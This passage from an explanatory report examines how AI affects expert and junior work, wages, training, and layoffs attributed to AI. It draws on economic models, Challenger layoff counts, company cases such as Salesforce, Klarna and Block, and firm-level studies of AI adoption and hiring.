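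The span narrows at first because AI cuts the need for juniors slightly faster than the need for experts. It widens later because the remaining juniors know so much that they rarely ask for help. With these parameters the initial narrowing is tiny and the number of experts falls throughout, so a narrower span doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for experts.

The amount juniors must know rises much more. The firm has more reason to pay for each junior's knowledge because it has fewer juniors to pay and each question to an expert costs as much as before. More reliable AI strengthens this effect because it leaves fewer mistakes to redo, which further reduces the number of juniors.

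Xu and colleagues get the opposite result when AI helps juniors with harder problems instead of doing tasks for them. The firm can then hire people who know less. Entry requirements also fall if AI answers some of the questions juniors would have taken to experts, or helps experts answer faster. In all these cases, the number of juniors each expert supports still falls before it rises, because less knowledgeable juniors ask for more help at first.

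### Who earns more

Ide and Talamàs ask what happens to wages when every firm can reorganise in this way. In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve, and each person becomes a worker or an expert, whichever pays more. AI has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can rent as many copies as they like. Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can work on its own with AI that can only advise people.

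The table gives the wages their model implies if knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each request for help takes half an expert's time. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| AI in the economy | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, works on its own | 0.27 | 2.00 |
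| Solves 85% of problems, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Solves 85% of problems, works on its own | 0.43 | 2.00 |

AI that only advises gives the least knowledgeable people cheap expert help without competing for their work. AI that works on its own benefits top experts most, because they can supervise it in place of human workers. When this autonomous AI is weak, it competes with the least knowledgeable people for work and also leaves them with worse advisers, because the best experts move to supervising AI. Stronger autonomous AI makes up for this by advising them itself.

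People who know exactly as much as the AI always earn less when it works on its own. In these examples, their wage falls from 0.58 to 0.43 with the weaker AI and from 1.00 to 0.85 with the stronger one. Total output is still higher than with AI that only advises, so there is a trade-off between output and equality.

Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile the evidence. The trials in which beginners gained most tested AI as an adviser, while agents that complete tasks alone are closer to autonomous AI. That would explain why the beginners' advantage has faded in software, but no study has yet tested this by giving similar workers both kinds of AI.

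In the model, AI also does not always concentrate work among fewer experts. Before AI, 24% of people in the example are experts. With the weaker AI working on its own, this rises to 47%, because there is so much AI work to supervise. With the stronger AI, it is at most 15%, because nobody who knows less than the AI can earn a living by giving advice.

Nobody is unemployed in these examples, because Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more problems worth solving than people and computers can solve. In an extension without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The top experts' gains also depend on the AI knowing less than they do, and they lose too once it can solve every problem.

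### Which tasks remain

Historical evidence suggests that automation's effect on experts differs by occupation. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on whether automation removes the easier or the harder parts of a job. If it removes the easier parts, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the harder parts, more people can do the job and pay falls.

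Computers took over routine tasks from American accounting and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept problem-solving work that required training. The inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as checking stock against records, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
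|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored a task as requiring more expertise if its description used rarer, more specialised words. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to others, and those that lost expert tasks tended to have the reverse. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

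Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because customers needed little more bookkeeping once it became cheap. The figures for these clerks alone can't show whether this is true, but the pattern across occupations makes it less likely that demand is the whole explanation.

If AI agents write code and developers review it, the argument implies fewer and better-paid developers, provided that reviewing code takes more expertise than writing it. In customer support, an AI assistant that supplies expert answers could instead let less skilled people do the job and hold down pay. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that the same technology can make some elite occupations harder to enter and open others to more people.

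In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) expect AI to affect work mainly by opening jobs to less skilled workers. Besides automation and augmentation, they model simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. They used a long-running survey of Americans to estimate how skills affect wages, and language models to rate how AI could change each task. Their model accounts for people changing occupations and learning at work.

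In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, almost entirely because of simplification. The occupations that grow most are often those whose relative wages fall most, as with the inventory clerks.

These forecasts depend heavily on who uses AI. Lower-skilled workers have adopted it more slowly, and when the model includes the cost of adoption, it still predicts greater equality, with the wage ratio falling by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%, nearly eliminating the gain predicted without that cost. The model also relies on ratings of how AI can change tasks, and employers may automate a task that was rated as one AI would make simpler for people.

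The simplification that Althoff and Reichardt describe resembles the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, because both let less skilled people do harder work. Both matter less if firms use agents to do that work instead. Autor and Thompson's evidence covers an earlier technology, so we can't tell from it whether firms will use AI to help less skilled people or to do the work without them.

### Where future experts come from

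If AI replaces juniors today, there may be fewer experts later. Employers who pay for training risk losing that money, because workers can take general skills to a rival. Junior work partly offsets this risk. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which lets the firm recover the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses this way of paying for training.

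AI can also make training more worthwhile, because a fully trained expert may produce more with AI. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare how much a fully trained worker produces with how much a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI produces. If the trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as the novice, training careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI, but if the ratio is lower, further progress in AI can make these careers collapse.

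Suppose a trained lawyer produces $500 of work an hour and a novice must produce $100 an hour to outperform AI. The ratio is 5, which is high enough for the firm to keep training novices. If AI improves until the novice must produce $250, the ratio falls to 2, and the firm may no longer find it worthwhile to train anyone. Training becomes worthwhile again if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output above about $680. In an interview with Kellogg Insight (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between two effects of AI, one that shrinks the profits from apprenticeships and one that increases them.

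Training can suffer even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026), each novice works for one expert and reaches that expert's skill level. The best experts train several novices. When AI does more of the routine work, each of these experts needs fewer novices, and the rest work for less skilled experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Output rises at once because more experts are producing, but more of the next generation learns from less skilled experts.

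As a simple example, suppose every working expert takes on n novices and each generation is the same size. Everyone in the next generation then learns from one of the most skilled 1/n of experts. If the share of experts above a skill level x falls in proportion to x^(−α), skill grows by a factor of n^(1/α) each generation. With α = 4, cutting n from 10 to 5 lowers that growth from 78% to 50%, even though every novice still has a job.

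Novices would pay to learn from the best experts because it would raise their later earnings. But they have no savings, can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, and can't accept a wage below zero. Experts therefore have too little reason to keep training positions that benefit novices more than they benefit the experts.

The effect can also go the other way, because if AI reduces the supervision each piece of work needs, the best experts can take on more work and more novices in total. Ide thinks early evidence of weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion. Limits on experts' attention could be one reason. At the software company, reviewers already had twice as much to read, and the share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell by nearly half. Developers learn from each other partly through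 such comments, so juniors there may be getting less teaching even while they keep their jobs.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the loss would be especially harmful because people learn to check AI's work by doing routine work themselves. They call the break in this learning the "Missing Junior Loop". They also expect experts to weaken their own position by recording what they know as training data for AI. A shortage of human checkers would matter less if AI learned to check such work reliably, but they think AI checking is unlikely to work well, because an AI checker can miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

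Firms do not have to stop hiring juniors. The economist Frank Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, calls replacing them with AI short-term thinking and argues that AI can help them take on more responsibility sooner. Job advertisements suggest that employers are changing junior roles as well as reconsidering how many to offer. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025. From late 2023, employers moved away from tasks that AI can speed up. For senior jobs, about 71% of the change came from advertising a different mix of jobs. For junior jobs, employers also substantially rewrote the tasks within similar jobs.

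Job postings list the tasks in a job but not who will teach the person hired. Ide points out that researchers do not yet have data on where the affected juniors go or whom they learn from. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If the experts at those firms are less skilled, such moves would slow growth in Ide's model.

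## Are the layoffs that companies attribute to AI caused by AI?

Some are, but probably fewer than companies report. Chatbots now do part of customer support agents' work, and a few companies have cut support staff as a result. Many other employers cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later, because they wanted to spend the money on AI, or for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

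Most news stories about AI layoffs use a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. The firm collects announcements of job cuts and records the reason each employer gives, without checking whether it is true. In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 cuts and attributed 20,992 of them (28%) to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

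Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Most of that fall reflects the mass layoffs that the federal government had announced in early 2025, rather than AI or changes at private employers. Without government jobs, cuts in the first eight months of the year were down only 15% (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report August 2026*, 2026).

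The AI figures in the table vary widely from month to month. Those for February to June come from Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), and those for January, July and September are differences between published running totals.

| Month, 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
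| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few big announcements can dominate a month's total, so the sixteenfold jump in cuts attributed to AI between October and November does not show that AI became that much better at replacing people. The payments company Block announced more than 4,000 cuts on 26 February, probably most of the 4,680 attributed to AI that month. Challenger also counts all of a plan's cuts when the plan is announced, even if they will take years. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced reductions that will run until 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, so this one plan probably explains much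 of the jump.

The 26 categories in Challenger's August report add up to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. If an employer cites both AI and weak sales, its cuts have to go under one or the other. Challenger has a separate category for automation that isn't AI, but it had only 1,353 cuts by August, compared with 116,175 for AI. Some of the cuts counted under AI may have come from older kinds of automation.

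Even if all these attributions were correct, AI would account for less than 1% of American job losses. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 12,900 a month in 2026, while at least 1.5 million workers lose their jobs in an ordinary month, according to Fortune (2026). All the cuts that Challenger recorded, for any reason, make up only about 4% of job losses, because most layoffs are never publicly announced.

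The count can therefore also miss layoffs that AI caused. A small accounting firm that dismisses two bookkeepers after buying new software is unlikely to issue a press release, and larger employers may prefer not to mention AI. O'Bannon (2026), in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, reports that most of the workers who suspected AI had never heard this from their employer. Their suspicion is weak evidence, since few dismissed workers see how the decision was made, but it is a reminder that the count can be too low as well as too high.

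### What AI was doing when companies cut staff

*The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog post that sorts AI-attributed layoffs by cause, suggests checking whether the company names a specific job that AI can do and whether the number of people in that job then falls.

AI seems to have caused the staff reduction at the software company Salesforce. The company reduced its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 by September 2025 while its own chatbot, Agentforce, answered customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said, "I need less heads."

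Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly passes. It said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but later backed away from the claim over quality and hired people again. It brought back only about 20 support staff after cutting its workforce by 40%, according to *Most 'AI Layoffs' Aren't AI Layoffs, Data Shows*, although critics often cite it as proof that AI layoffs fail. If that figure is right, those 20 equal about 3% of the 700 agents, so AI seems to have continued doing most of the agents' work, even though it did some of it badly.

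Block is harder to judge. It dismissed about 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). Its employees were already using AI, including Goose, a tool the company had built. But Mason reports in *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that Block's share price had lagged and that the company had been restructuring since 2024. Block had also grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to about 13,000 in 2023, according to the website Parameter. Even after the cut, it had about 50% more employees than in 2019.

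Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied in an interview with Fortune (2026) that the company was bloated. Gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that increase would come from having fewer employees. The same profit divided among 6,000 people instead of 10,000 is $1.67 million each, and a 20% rise in profit would account for the rest. Meeting the target would be evidence of a productivity gain from AI only if the remaining staff didn't work longer hours and the products didn't get worse. Ahuja and Dorsey also wanted the restructuring to fit where they believed the world was heading, which suggests that they were acting partly on a forecast.

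Procter & Gamble wants 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, and AI is one of the reasons it gives, according to *Human Resources Director*. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the company plans to make the cuts through automation. The company may not need many layoffs. It would reach its target by attrition if between 5% and 9% of these workers left each year and it replaced none of them, and both rates are well below the average American quit rate.

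The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts, and CFi.CN reports that the company has an AI efficiency project under way. That could mean software that settles claims by itself, or a target that managers must meet however they can. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. One month with a few big announcements is not enough evidence that the industry has started to automate office work on a large scale, though it may have.

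### The case that AI is a pretext

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase in February 2026 but added that AI was also displacing some workers, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026).

Companies have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. Layoffs caused by weak sales or overhiring are bad news for shareholders, whereas replacing workers with new technology sounds like progress. CBS News reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Block's shares rose by more than 20% in early trading after its announcement. Other chief executives will have noticed the rise, although investors might have welcomed a cut of that size whatever the explanation.

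Layoff announcements sometimes give other reasons before AI. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed about 700 people in May 2026, its chief executive's memo cited market conditions first and then AI, according to Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026). Axios (2026) also found that Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify all linked staff cuts or restructuring to AI, but that none appears to have given investors concrete figures on AI productivity beforehand. Companies that had measured such gains would have good reason to publish them.

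Changes in the Challenger count are also consistent with employers relabelling other layoffs as AI layoffs. Employers attributed about 11,700 cuts a month to restructuring in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and about 9,200 a month from January to August 2026. Cuts attributed to market and economic conditions also fell, from about 22,000 a month to 13,000, while those attributed to AI roughly tripled. But the figures would look much the same if business conditions had improved and AI had replaced more people.

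Layoffs can also be a way to pay for AI. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash, at a time when both were spending heavily on data centres. SIEPR also lists this as a reason for layoffs, along with over-hiring during the pandemic. Workers laid off to free up money for AI would probably have kept their jobs if AI did not exist, so AI is a cause of these layoffs in the ordinary sense. This isn't displacement, though, because AI does not do their former work. The company either does less of that work or spreads it among the remaining staff.

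AI could have caused all 142,393 cuts of 2026 without any visible effect on national productivity, because they amount to roughly one in a thousand American jobs. One popular argument for AI washing is therefore weak. Oxford Economics reasons that productivity would be rising faster if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. That is evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the layoffs companies have announced.

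### The case that AI is the cause

The evidence is strongest in customer support, where AI can do a whole category of work and managers can count how much of it gets done. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in September and October 2025 and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff in response to AI or planned to do so by early 2027. In the same survey, 85% were giving their agents wider responsibilities, so many of those who had cut staff or planned to were also redesigning the job.

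Evidence from large companies also suggests that talk about AI is not only for show. Goldman Sachs economists reviewed third-quarter 2025 earnings commentary from nearly all S&P 500 companies. Those that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year, Fortune (2025) reports. But this pattern could also arise because a company in trouble has reason both to stop hiring and to tell investors a hopeful story about AI.

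Goldman also estimated that AI caused net losses of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in the most exposed American industries in 2025, according to Reuters' *Global Companies Cutting Jobs to Invest in AI* (2026). Challenger's count for that year averages about 4,600 a month, but Goldman's net figure also includes jobs that employers left unfilled. If Goldman is right, companies could be exaggerating AI's role in particular layoffs while the Challenger total still understates how many jobs AI removed.

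Lisa Simon, chief economist of the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that the big layoff announcements aren't credible but that AI is "enabling a lot of the hiring decline" (republished in The Irish Times, 2026). Companies find that existing staff can do a little more, so they can hire fewer people. This is plausible because a small gain per worker rarely makes an existing employee redundant, but it can easily make the next hire unnecessary.

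### What executives report in surveys

The most widely quoted evidence that companies cut too early is a December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives by Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute. Tom's Hardware gives the main answers:

| What the executive's company had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Cut staff in anticipation of what AI would do | about 60% |
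| Hired fewer people in anticipation of what AI would do | 29% |
| Made large staff cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

The headline of the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), comes from the ratio of 60% to 2%. But the two figures are not comparable, because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% covers cuts in general. The report's wording is "actual or planned headcount reductions", as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. A company that dismissed 3% of its staff because a chatbot had taken over the simplest support cases would not be counted in the 2%.

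The three answers add up to 91%, which suggests that each executive could choose only one. A company that made some cuts because of AI that already worked and others in anticipation of it would then have had to pick one reason. This would also explain why the press release says nearly 90% "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI, a figure that looks like the sum of the 60% who cut staff and the 29% who hired less.

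*McKinsey's AI job losses fall short of forecasts (2026)* describes a survey in which only 14% of respondents reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and two-thirds reported little or no AI-related change. Planned cuts and different samples may explain part of the gap between 14% and 60%, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many companies have cut jobs because of AI.

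The McKinsey survey does support the more general point that executives expect too much too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, more than twice the share that later reported a reduction. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%. Chief financial officers also describe productivity gains that are still "more of a wish than a realized fact", according to Fortune (2026).

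If AI caused the layoffs by taking over work, they should be more common at companies where AI works better. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same at companies with high returns from the technology as at those with modest or negative returns.

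This is good evidence that success with AI did not distinguish companies that cut staff from those that didn't, but it is weaker evidence about any particular layoff. Gartner reports that these companies reduced their workforces, not that they did so because of AI, and its survey has no comparison group of large companies without automation. The rates could also be equal even if the cuts differed in size, with one company losing 2% of its staff and another 20%. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who led the research, told Fortune that the cuts looked like a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts".

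Layoffs may also reduce the returns from AI. Mark Ma and colleagues studied millions of employee reviews alongside hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements. Ma reports in Fortune (2026) that job cuts made staff more hostile to AI, and that staff attitudes were among the best predictors of whether AI raised a firm's productivity. A company could therefore successfully replace some workers with AI and still get ordinary returns because the remaining staff avoid using it.

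Many employers later rehire for some of the roles they cut. In a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half, according to Human Resources Director. Some said their AI tools needed more human judgement than expected. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives a lower figure from other studies: about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

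Rehiring fits honest overconfidence about AI better than it fits AI washing, although it is usually presented as further proof of AI washing. A company that wrongly believed its chatbot could handle refunds would have to hire staff back, while a company that used AI as an excuse to remove staff it didn't need would have little reason to do so.

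## What happens to staff numbers in firms that adopt AI?

Staff numbers have changed little at most firms that adopt AI. However, small American companies that spend heavily on AI have grown quickly, while listed companies that tell investors about their use of AI have added staff more slowly than similar companies. Researchers can now track employment and hiring after adoption instead of relying on the reasons employers give for layoffs. The main difficulty is isolating AI's effect, because firms choose whether and when to adopt it, and a firm that is about to grow may be more likely to buy it.

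### Small firms that spend heavily on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) combined data on what 21,559 American firms paid AI vendors with monthly estimates of each firm's staff. The payment data came from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment. The staff estimates came from Revelio Labs, which builds them from people's online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers ranked adopters by their AI spending per employee in those three months and classed the top third as heavy spenders.

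| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth in the year before adoption | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount | not applicable | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | not applicable | −1.7% | +12.0% |

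Staff figures for firms that never adopted AI are for December 2024. The effects are averages over the first two years, and neither is statistically significant among light spenders.

The estimates come from an event study, which lines firms up by the month each adopted AI and tracks their headcount before and after. Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that would adopt later but had not done so yet, rather than with firms that never adopt, which were growing more slowly all along. If one firm started paying for AI in March 2024 and a similar one in March 2025, the second firm's headcount during the twelve months in between indicates what the first firm's might have been without AI.

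Among heavy spenders, the gap was 2% after three months, 7% after six, 21% after a year and 32% after eighteen months. The overall average is only 10% because many firms adopted AI too recently for the data to cover their later months. Heavy spenders added staff even in jobs that AI can partly do, with 7% more engineers and 6% more customer service staff. Entry-level workers' share of the workforce rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders and fell by 0.5 points at light ones.

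Before adoption, the heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people in total, and the light spenders about 768,000. A 10.2% rise at the heavy spenders would add about 4,500 jobs, while a 0.6% fall at the light spenders would remove about 4,600. These estimates are rough because the percentages average over firms of very different sizes, and the true effect at light spenders could be anything from a fall of nearly 4% to a rise of nearly 3%. So we can't tell from the study whether AI adopters as a whole gained or lost jobs.

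### Did AI cause the growth?

Comparing early adopters with later ones removes much of the difference in growth before adoption, but not all of it. Heavy spenders' headcount differed from the comparison group's by a statistically significant amount in 3 of the 11 earlier months that the researchers checked, when chance alone should produce such a difference in about one month in twenty.

A more serious problem is that something else, such as new funding, may lead a firm to buy AI and hire people at the same time. Venture capital investors had backed 34% of adopters but under 10% of firms that never adopted. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million in March, buys coding agents in April and hires ten people over the next year. Until March, its headcount looks like that of a similar start-up that hasn't raised money yet, so comparing the two firms' earlier headcounts wouldn't reveal the problem.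 The estimated effect of AI would then include hiring that the investors paid for.

Firms also seem to spend too little on AI for it to be the whole explanation. At $33.67 a month per employee, a firm with 27 employees spends about $11,000 a year on AI. Ten per cent more staff would be nearly three people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. Software can be worth far more than its price, so AI could have caused some of this hiring. But it's hard to believe that such modest spending made firms 32% larger within eighteen months.

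The strongest result is for the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Employment at heavy spenders on AI there grew by 13.4%, though the plausible range is about 1% to 27%. There was no sign that their growth differed from other firms' before adoption. No other sector had a statistically significant gain. Hampole and colleagues also found faster employment growth at adopters, using companies' old recruiting ties to universities to separate the effect of AI from that of good management. So AI probably caused part of the growth at these firms, but how much is unknown.

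The sample isn't representative either, because it covers only firms that spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp and had at least five employees. A firm drops out in any month when it falls below either limit. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses OpenAI's internal data, also finds differences between adopters and other firms. Listed American companies with ChatGPT Enterprise are larger and more valuable, and spend more on research, than those without it.

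Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, so both companies have an interest in showing that their data is useful. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter about the results, Kharazian advises young people to pick employers that use AI and tells business owners who saw no gains to "keep at it". This advice makes sense only if AI caused the growth. The study also concludes that its evidence contradicts chief executives who blame layoffs on AI, but an average rise in staff at small firms is compatible with layoffs caused by AI at a company like Salesforce.

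### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and customer support staff. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updated the work with records to December 2024, and its slightly wider intervals rule out effects larger than 2%.

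Their results for pay show why it matters to look at the years before adoption. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The whole premium existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots did not cause it.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Total hours changed by the same amount at both, to within 2%. Hiring and departures did not change. Early-career workers' share of employment also changed by the same amount at both, to within a third of a percentage point. Across the occupations studied, that share fell by about 0.6 points between late 2022 and late 2024. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, chatbot adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of the fall.

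Selection is less of a problem here than in the Ramp data. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots within an occupation, which means that similar workplaces often took different approaches. The method can also detect changes when they occur. It showed that chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users since ChatGPT's release.

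The null result is less surprising given that chatbots saved only 3% of work time on average, according to the 2025 version. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into a staffing cut, hours would have fallen by only about 3%. The expected difference between workplaces that supported chatbot use and those that didn't is smaller still, because 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even without their employer's support. The study could therefore have missed a gap of less than 2%. It is good evidence that chatbots did not cause large staff cuts in Denmark by the end of 2024, but it doesn't show that employers would leave staffing unchanged after a 15% or 30% gain.

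Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. This differs from the Bank of Korea survey, in which time saved was unrelated to changes in output. Both findings rely on workers' own accounts, and people may be reluctant to tell a survey that they spend the time resting. About 17% of users at workplaces with a chatbot policy had entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

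### Job advertisements and listed companies

A firm that needs fewer people may stop advertising jobs long before its headcount falls. In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) looked for this in online advertisements from about 1.05 million American firms between September 2023 and November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier advertisements that asked for experience with AI or machine learning.

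Firms that asked for these skills posted slightly more jobs in the following months. If AI caused the whole difference, it raised job postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13%. Liu and Webber treat this as zero and don't claim that AI caused it. They also compared 72 industries using the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and found no fall in postings where use was higher.

Job adverts for AI specialists are a limited measure of AI adoption. A firm can give all its accountants a chatbot without mentioning AI in a job advert, and a firm recruiting machine-learning engineers is probably expanding anyway. The study also counts all of a firm's postings together, so an employer that replaced ten clerical vacancies with ten technical ones would show no change.

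*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of slower hiring. The researchers used a language model to search transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls. They counted a company as an adopter if it described using or investing in AI, rather than just discussing the technology in general, in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had similar size, profits, debt and past growth but never adopted AI.

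After ChatGPT's release, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies (95% confidence interval: 0.1 to 1.3 points). Revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, but this result is only marginally significant. Over the whole period since 2018, the slowdown in employment growth was largest, at 1.9 points, in mid-sized companies by assets. It was not statistically significant in the smallest or largest companies.

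Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT's release, but their estimate for the earlier years was also negative, at −0.3 points, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. They acknowledge that a company may start talking about AI just as it begins a restructuring it had already planned. As with layoff announcements, this timing could make AI appear to slow hiring, whereas a start-up that starts talking about AI when it raises funding would make AI appear to speed hiring up.

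### Freelancers who don't appear on the payroll

Firms can also use AI to replace freelancers rather than employees. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked Ramp customers that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. More than half of those that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the second quarter of 2025. The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

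Some of the fall in freelancer use would have happened without AI. Many firms hire a freelancer for a single project, so a group of firms chosen because they used freelancers in 2022 will use fewer of them later. Stevens therefore compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers. Those that had relied on them most cut their use of freelancers the most and also increased their AI spending the most. This is better evidence that AI replaced freelancers, but the heaviest users also had the furthest to fall to return to normal, and their spending already differed from other firms' before ChatGPT was released.

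Among the firms most reliant on freelancers, each $1 less spent on the marketplaces came with about $0.03 more spent on AI. In the next most reliant group, the figure was $0.30. These figures don't show what it costs to have AI do a freelancer's work, because employees may now do some of that work with AI's help, firms may have stopped needing some of it, and the data leave out AI bought from Google and Microsoft. Stevens does not claim that total employment fell.

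The result affects how to interpret headcount growth at firms that spend heavily on AI. Suppose a start-up stops paying three freelance designers and hires one full-time designer who works with AI. Its headcount rises by one, although two fewer people work for it. Kharazian and colleagues count only employees, so their estimates could include some growth of this kind.

### What executives expect

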